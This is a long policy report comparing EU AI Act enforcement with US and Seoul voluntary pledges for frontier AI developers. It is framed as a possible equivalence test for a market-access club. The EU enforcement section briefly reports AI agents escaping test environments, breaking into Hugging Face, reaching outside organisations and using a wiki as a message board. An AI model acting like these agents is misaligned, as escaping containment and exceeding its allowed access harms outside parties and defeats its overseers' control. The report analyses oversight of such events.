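| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property or the environment, or to people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

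The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office alone supervises these duties, so a developer does not have to deal with 27 national regulators. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, describes the powers the Commission has held since 2 August 2026.

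| Article | Power | Known use by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer before giving an order under Article 93. If the developer offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

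The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a request for information or for refusing access to a model.

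According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described those questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's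 use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and Google reported something similar in September.

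So far, the reporting duty has worked poorly in these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has admitted this. The duty already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet punish a breach.

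OpenAI filed a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. According to press accounts, OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

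In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen has confirmed that requests went to developers of the most advanced models, but has not named any. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open its first formal cases, against the same two companies, within weeks. Relaying that report, Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip into January.

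### Whether the duties reach models in testing

A formal case would probably depend on whether Article 2(8) exempts the tests during which the agents escaped, which the Act leaves unclear. The article excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have raised this exemption as an objection to the investigation.

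The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The Code fits this reading, since it calls for continuous risk assessment and reporting by developers. The Commission's position on the RubyGems incident also fits, because OpenAI could not have owed a report on an escape from testing if the Act did not cover testing at all.

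Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market. Some of its remedies also fit unreleased models poorly, since the Commission cannot withdraw a model that nobody has released. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, and some of these tests reached real companies' computers. But the Act defines that phrase as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the intended purpose of these agents.

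Whether the Act covers internal testing would affect any equivalence test based on it. If it does, a foreign regime that ignored internal testing would have a serious gap. If it does not, a club could hardly reject a country for having the same gap as the EU, and Members who wanted internal testing covered would need to write it into the club's own standard. Until the Commission or a court decides, an examiner would be comparing foreign rules with a benchmark whose scope is disputed.

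### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation, amended the Act but left the duties for frontier models largely unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the proposal was under negotiation, observed that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93. The Commission began to use those powers in August 2026.

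The amendment does contain a small equivalence test for products that fall under both the AI Act and older EU safety laws. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens* (2026) allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act requirements where those older laws give an equivalent level of protection. The test compares two sets of binding EU rules and concerns high-risk systems, so neither a foreign country nor a frontier model developer can use it to claim equivalence.

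### Foreign developers and the missing equivalence decision

The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An American company therefore has the same duties as the French company Mistral, and cannot satisfy them just by obeying American law. A company based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative in the EU.

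EU data protection law and the rules for clearing houses both let the Commission declare another country's regime good enough. The AI Act contains no such power for general-purpose models. The nearest provision, Article 39, lets a body in another country check whether high-risk AI systems meet EU requirements, if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Article 39 covers the inspecting bodies rather than their country's rules, and frontier models do not undergo these inspections.

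A foreign developer could still present the tests and reports it produces under its home country's law as evidence that it meets Article 55, since the Act accepts other adequate means of showing compliance. The AI Office would judge that evidence company by company, and would learn little from it about other developers in the same country. To join a club that recognised whole regimes, the EU would probably have to amend the Act or conclude an agreement that overrode it.

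### The EU regime against the five criteria

The Act covers developers well because it applies whether or not they agree to it. Meta declined to sign the Code and still has to comply with Article 55. The main weaknesses are the dispute over testing and the Act's dependence on the EU market. A developer that kept its best model for internal use, or sold it only outside the EU, might have no obligations to the AI Office.

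The Act's requirements are strict about process but lenient about outcomes. Developers must look for severe risks, measure them and set limits, though they choose the limits themselves. A foreign regime could therefore match the Act without government licensing or a fixed safety threshold. It would need to cover the same four duties, including security and incident reporting, in enough detail for a regulator to tell when a developer had neglected them.

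The EU AI Act differs from voluntary pledges in legal force, because a company that leaves the voluntary Code is still bound by Article 55, whereas dropping a pledge may leave a company with no legal obligation. Critics can fairly point out that most of the practical detail is in the Code, which nobody has to sign, and that a country with good pledges might have much the same text.

The duties in the Act easily pass FATF's test for enforceable means, while the details in the Code are best seen as an official interpretation of those duties. A competent authority has approved the Code, and its requirements are fairly clear. FATF allows the sanction to be in a separate document if the link is clear, but the link between the Code and the Act's fines is indirect. If a signatory reported a stolen model after three weeks instead of five days, the Commission could not fine it just for missing the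 Code's deadline. It would have to show that three weeks was an "undue delay" under Article 55, and the Code's deadline would be strong evidence of that. A club should not require a foreign country to have turned every detail into law when the EU has not done so.

The EU has broad supervisory powers but limited resources to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, also describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. No developer has yet paid a fine under these rules, so the EU would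 currently score poorly on FATF's standard for the use of sanctions.

Evidence of results is weaker still. Incidents kept happening after the duties took effect, and at least one required report never arrived. Four months is too short to show whether enforcement will change this. The evidence is also hard to interpret because the EU supervises many of the same companies that made the American pledges. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to build separate models for different jurisdictions because large models are expensive to train. If an American company tests a model carefully before releasing it worldwide, the cause could be its pledge, its duties in Europe or its own commercial interest, so an examiner might credit the American regime for an effect of EU law.

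A club therefore could not reasonably require every applicant to have a record of successful enforcement, because the EU would fail that test along with the countries that rely on pledges. It could instead give new regulators a fixed period, perhaps two or three years, to show results. But this would only help countries that already had a regulator with the power to act.

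## What the White House and Seoul pledges say, and which governments rely on them

In July 2023, two years before the EU's duties for frontier models took effect, the leading American developers publicly promised at the White House to do some of the same things. They made another set of promises, alongside companies from several other countries, around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. For each pledge, an examiner would want to know who promised what to whom, what would count as a breach, who would notice one, and how a company could leave.

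### The White House pledge

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to:

1. test their models with internal and external red teams, who look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
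3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

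The promises have no clear recipient. The White House obtained and published them, but the document gives no one, including the White House, the right to demand that the companies keep them.

Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the models people were using in 2023 fell outside the pledge. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were building models to rival GPT-4, so the July scope would have required nothing of many of them. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore covers models more powerful than the company's own best. It is also looser in places. For example, red teams need to consider the listed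 dangers only where these are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The word "current" leaves some doubt about what the July version covers today. If it means July 2023, the pledge now covers every leading model, because they are all far stronger than GPT-4. If it means the frontier at any given time, a company whose new model only equals its best rival has no duties for that model. The first reading is more natural, given the named examples, but no one is responsible for deciding which is correct.

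A company that released a major new model without any safety report would plainly have broken its word. But pledges to "invest", "prioritize" or "work toward" something let each company decide how much is enough. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score anyone, and one of those questions was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The average score was 53 per cent, based only on what companies had disclosed. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in 2023 that commentators had raised similar doubts, pointing out that the companies already tested their models and that the pledge did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them.

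The commitments also lack a rule about what to do with bad test results. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists principles for release decisions and a position on publishing model weights among the notable omissions. The preamble describes a duty to ensure products are safe before release, but a company could find that its model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, report this responsibly, release the model anyway, and still meet every numbered commitment.

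The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies complied with the pledge or to tell the public what they had done. Wang and colleagues consider this the pledge's main design flaw.

There is no procedure for leaving either. The companies "intend" the White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the document does not specify whose regulations. A signatory could argue that the EU AI Act ended its pledge in August 2025, or that California's SB 53 did, but it could also stop complying without giving a reason.

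The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and never presented them as a substitute for law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the September signatories, described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 but left the pledges alone, so the temporary promises have outlasted the main federal measure meant to build on them.

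### The Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge does cover release decisions. Sixteen companies agreed to it in May 2024, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists companies added in February 2025, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

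Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

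Under the Seoul pledge, each company sets its own thresholds. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit any international agreements that government has joined. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reported that ministers from 27 countries and the EU said at the same summit that they aimed to develop shared thresholds. Without shared thresholds, the clause on international agreements has little effect.

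Suppose two companies test equally dangerous models. One has declared it intolerable for a model to help a novice make a known pathogen, while the other draws the line at helping an expert make a new one. If both models could help the novice but not the expert, the first company would have to fix its model or hold it back to keep the Seoul pledge, while the second could release its model and still keep the pledge.

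A company may also change its thresholds, since signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they explain the change publicly. If a model crossed a threshold, a company could therefore publish a new framework with a higher threshold, give its reasons, and release the model. That would go against the purpose of setting thresholds in advance, but the pledge does not rule it out. The remaining clear breaches are failing to publish a framework, releasing a model above the company's own current threshold, and changing the framework without explanation. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists, but they would usually need the company's test results to catch a release above a threshold.

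The companies that signed the Seoul pledge did not agree to any outside inspection. They pledged to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge their models and their compliance. They may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should share more with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The pledge has no end date or withdrawal procedure and, unlike the White House commitments, does not lapse when regulation takes effect.

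A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain announced the pledge with South Korea but was not the home government of any of the original sixteen signatories. Google DeepMind works largely from London, but Google's headquarters are in California.

The leaders of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries also made a statement at Seoul, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished. A government might cite it because EU data protection law lets an examiner count a country's international commitments. But an examiner would probably give it little weight, since it is a political declaration in favour of international cooperation on AI and puts no duty on any developer.

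### American testing by agreement

Besides collecting pledges, the US government has tested frontier models since 2024 through a small centre in the Commerce Department, by agreement with the developers. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

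Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

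The American centre's evaluations are serious technical work and the best evidence the American regime has for an equivalence test. The centre has done dozens of them without the power to require any, while the EU's AI Office, which does have that power, has not announced any. A developer can refuse to sign, and the centre cannot order a fix if a test goes badly. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements".

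The centre's purpose might also trouble a foreign examiner. According to NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre focuses its safety testing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A club that refused to recognise the American regime might therefore have to argue its case with the body that did the testing. The centre's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

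The government added a second voluntary arrangement in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models".
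2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

The order provides for access up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. This is weaker than the access 30 days before release that press accounts often describe. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might not be covered.

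The order told officials to design a framework setting out the details. They finished it in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have seen it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

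Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A club would probably want the home authority to share information, as the EU does for clearing houses. If American developers may not show an unreleased model to a foreign regulator, the club would have to rely on American testers' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### The export directive of June 2026

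On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used binding power to direct Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). According to the think tank CEPA, Amazon had reportedly raised concerns about cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic disagreed. The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

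OpenAI next limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is now "voluntary" only in name, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the June order a de facto preapproval regime.

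If they are correct, the United States is in one respect stricter than the EU, which does not require approval before release. The practice looks like licensing in those two cases, but Conner goes a little too far in saying it contradicts the order. Section 3(c) states only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing scheme. Export control law is a separate power, which the order does not change.

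The directive would probably earn limited credit in an equivalence test. It shows that Washington can stop the release of a frontier model within days without the developer's consent, which is more than many governments could do. But it applied to two models from one company, and it did not set out what other developers had to do to avoid the same treatment. It also restricted access by foreigners, including everyone the other club members would be trying to protect, so it is poor evidence that US rules keep those people safe. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA.

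### Governments that rest mainly on pledges

The United States is the most important case because most of the leading developers are there. Three other governments with no binding frontier rules have taken part in the same summits, but they have far fewer developers to govern.

| Government, late 2026 | What it relies on | Binding power over frontier developers | Original Seoul signatories with headquarters there |
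|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Both pledges; testing agreements with five developers; the June 2026 framework | No frontier AI statute, though bills are before Congress; export controls | 9 of 16 |
| United Kingdom | The Seoul pledge; testing by agreement at its AI Security Institute | No frontier AI statute | None |
| Japan | Guidance; a 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no penalties for developers | No binding safety duties for frontier models | None |
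| Singapore | Guidance and voluntary testing tools | No frontier AI statute | None |

The entries for Japan and Singapore are consistent with the survey of twenty middle powers. South Korea hosted the summit but does not belong in the table because it has a framework act. France does not belong there either, because Mistral is subject to the EU AI Act.

Britain has had trouble testing AI models under voluntary agreements, and it had no law with which to demand access. Four major developers promised at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let Britain's institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three had not yet done so. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

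An examiner assessing Britain, Japan and Singapore might care less about current developers than about future ones. If an American company moved its training to a data centre in Singapore, a regime of guidance and pledges would let the company decide whether to test the model. A club worried about compute havens would find that hard to accept, even though none of the three countries has behaved like one.

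### How the pledges measure up

The pledges cover the main American developers, including Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. However, xAI signed at Seoul but was not among the sixteen White House signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original Seoul signatories, and a company founded tomorrow would have no obligations under either pledge. Seoul also defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company could decide that its new model was slightly behind and treat it as exempt, even if the model was far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A foreign examiner could not judge the June framework's coverage at all, because its threshold is classified.

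A club that considered only today's largest American developers would probably rate the pledges well on coverage. If it counted only developers that are bound whether or not they agree, the score would have to be zero, though this arguably counts the lack of legal force twice.

Together, the White House and Seoul pledges at least roughly match three of the four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act: testing models, assessing and reducing risk, and maintaining security. The Seoul pledge is clearer than the Act about models still in development. Its signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life and, if necessary, not to develop it at all, while lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers internal testing.

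Incident reporting is the largest gap. The companies promised to work towards sharing information, but neither pledge requires them to report a serious incident to anyone by any deadline. The EU's Code also names four risks that every signatory must consider, whereas Seoul lets each company choose its severe risks. CSIS places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. The pledges' content might pass a test of adequate protection if developers added a reporting duty, but a test of essentially equivalent protection would be harder, mainly because a company can rewrite its own thresholds at any time.

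The White House and Seoul pledges fail the test of legal force, though they share some features with what FATF calls "enforceable means". Parts of both texts are clear enough to count as requirements, and governments announced and published them. But publication by a government is weaker than approval by an authority that can enforce the text, and neither pledge comes with a sanction. The testing agreements and the June framework are also voluntary.

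One possible route to legal force is consumer protection law. A company that repeats a pledge to its customers, as OpenAI did by publishing the July 2023 list on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*, may be liable if it breaks that pledge. Liability would depend on what the company told the public, and the law would not oblige a company to make the pledge or keep renewing it.

The United States has capable testers, and Britain has an institute that does similar work. An examiner might give both some credit for finding problems, and it would be odd to give them less credit than the EU, which has barely begun. But neither can require a developer to submit a model, and neither is responsible for checking whether companies keep their White House or Seoul promises. The American testers also cover a narrower set of risks than the EU does, and the Associated Press report casts doubt on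 their independence.

Neither pledge sets a penalty for breaking it beyond bad publicity. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its two newest models because of the June directive, but the government did not accuse the company of breaking a pledge. Keeping every promise in both pledges would not have protected it.

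## Whether companies have kept their pledges

The fifth criterion is results in practice. Nobody has an official duty to collect evidence of these for the White House and Seoul pledges. University researchers, non-profit groups and journalists have collected it instead, mostly by reading what the companies publish. They can usually tell whether a company has issued a document it promised, but seldom whether its staff follow it.

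### Scores for the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues checked all sixteen signatories against their 30 yes-or-no questions, making 480 decisions in all. They took the wording of each question directly from the commitments. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, product policies and blog posts.

Scores averaged 53 per cent, ranging from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Companies that signed in the first round also tended to do better than those that joined later.

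Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity around the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees could access them. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

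Wang and colleagues gave a 1 when company documents were enough to show that a company had taken a given action, and a 0 in every other case, including when they found nothing. A zero therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on reporting about new models, required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights very carefully and scored zero because it didn't publish how. Secrecy can be reasonable, since a detailed public account of the defences might help a thief. Some signatories also mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

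A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that a company described doing something, and nobody checked the description. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company that journalists had caught breaking a promise would have kept its point. They chose this rule for fairness, and they note that it lets companies control their own scores. The 53 per cent is best read as a measure of how much the companies disclosed.

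In an equivalence test under the *Schrems* standard, missing evidence counts against the foreign country even if nobody has shown a breach, because the examiner has to find that the country ensures protection. A government that relied on the White House pledge would have had little to show an examiner on the security of model weights, which is one of the four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

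The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, since several signatories were already testing their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report, about six months after signing, what they have done under each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, and they are hard to reconstruct now.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

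The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required a public document, the safety framework, by a fixed date in February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. The number of missing documents is a matter of fact, but the grades are the group's opinion of the documents' quality. They ranged from a B− for Anthropic to an F for six companies. The group also criticised companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague risk thresholds.

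More companies published policies later in the year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December. Its online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories | Joined later |
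|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, ten of the sixteen original signatories had kept their most basic promise. The ten include all the leading American developers, which is the strongest point in the pledge's favour. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by independent experts for a group of governments, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks that November, more than double the number at the start of the year.

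By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework, a clear breach of their pledges. Neither has faced any penalty beyond bad grades. Mistral, however, signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have written an unpublished framework for the AI Office. If so, EU law did more than Mistral's own pledge to get the company to write one.

Besides publishing a framework, signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below their threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on both of METR's lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the end of 2025, then, six of the twenty signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of the promise.

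*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and concluded that the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent, triple the median of about 18 per cent. Most companies could therefore do far better by adopting practices their competitors already use.

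### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the seven was Robert Trager, whose proposal for certifying countries is the model for the market-access club. The experts gave letter grades and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A+ worth 4.3, and averaged them.

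| Developer | Seoul pledge | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | F | 0.47 |
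| Mistral | Signed | No | F | 0.33 |

Signing the pledge does not reliably predict a company's score. Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU Code but came last, while Alibaba signed neither and scored higher. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

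Axios also points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. An examiner should expect severe marking. The factual entries in the grading sheets are more useful than the grades, and a few of them bear directly on the pledges:

- No company had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do dangerous things, compared with people working without it.
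- Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.
- OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.
- OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents.

The companies' promise to share information about risks shows how hard such pledges are to verify. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared information or what they had shared. They may well have kept this promise, but nobody outside the Forum could confirm it.

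The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem in its own work. It cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

Its entries on the Seoul pledge also depend on a survey that companies fill in themselves. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own answer, and could not say how far Meta had implemented its framework. In 2026 Meta returned the survey and xAI did not. Meta's entry now reads "substantially implemented" and xAI's reads "in progress". The simpler explanation is that the entries changed because of who returned the survey, though both companies may have changed their conduct within eight months.

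### How company policies compare with the EU Code

Even if conduct is hard to observe, an American official could argue that the companies have at least committed themselves to what Europe requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Oxford, provides the best support for this argument. For each measure in the safety and security part of the Code, the group searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages on the same subject. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

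The Code's drafters therefore mostly wrote down practices that part of the industry already claimed to follow. This strengthens the case that a country's pledge-based regime is comparable in content. It also weakens the complaint that the European rules are outlandish.

The study by Stelling and colleagues is much weaker evidence on the criterion of results. They compared company documents with the third draft of the Code, not the version that the Commission published that July, and did not test whether any company did what its policy described. They state that their work does not indicate legal compliance. Even if five of the more than a dozen companies have a passage relevant to a given measure, most may have none, and a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles.

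The comparison is also a snapshot of July 2025, and companies have rewritten several of the policies since.

### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and specified the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Other developers and several legislatures later borrowed from its design.

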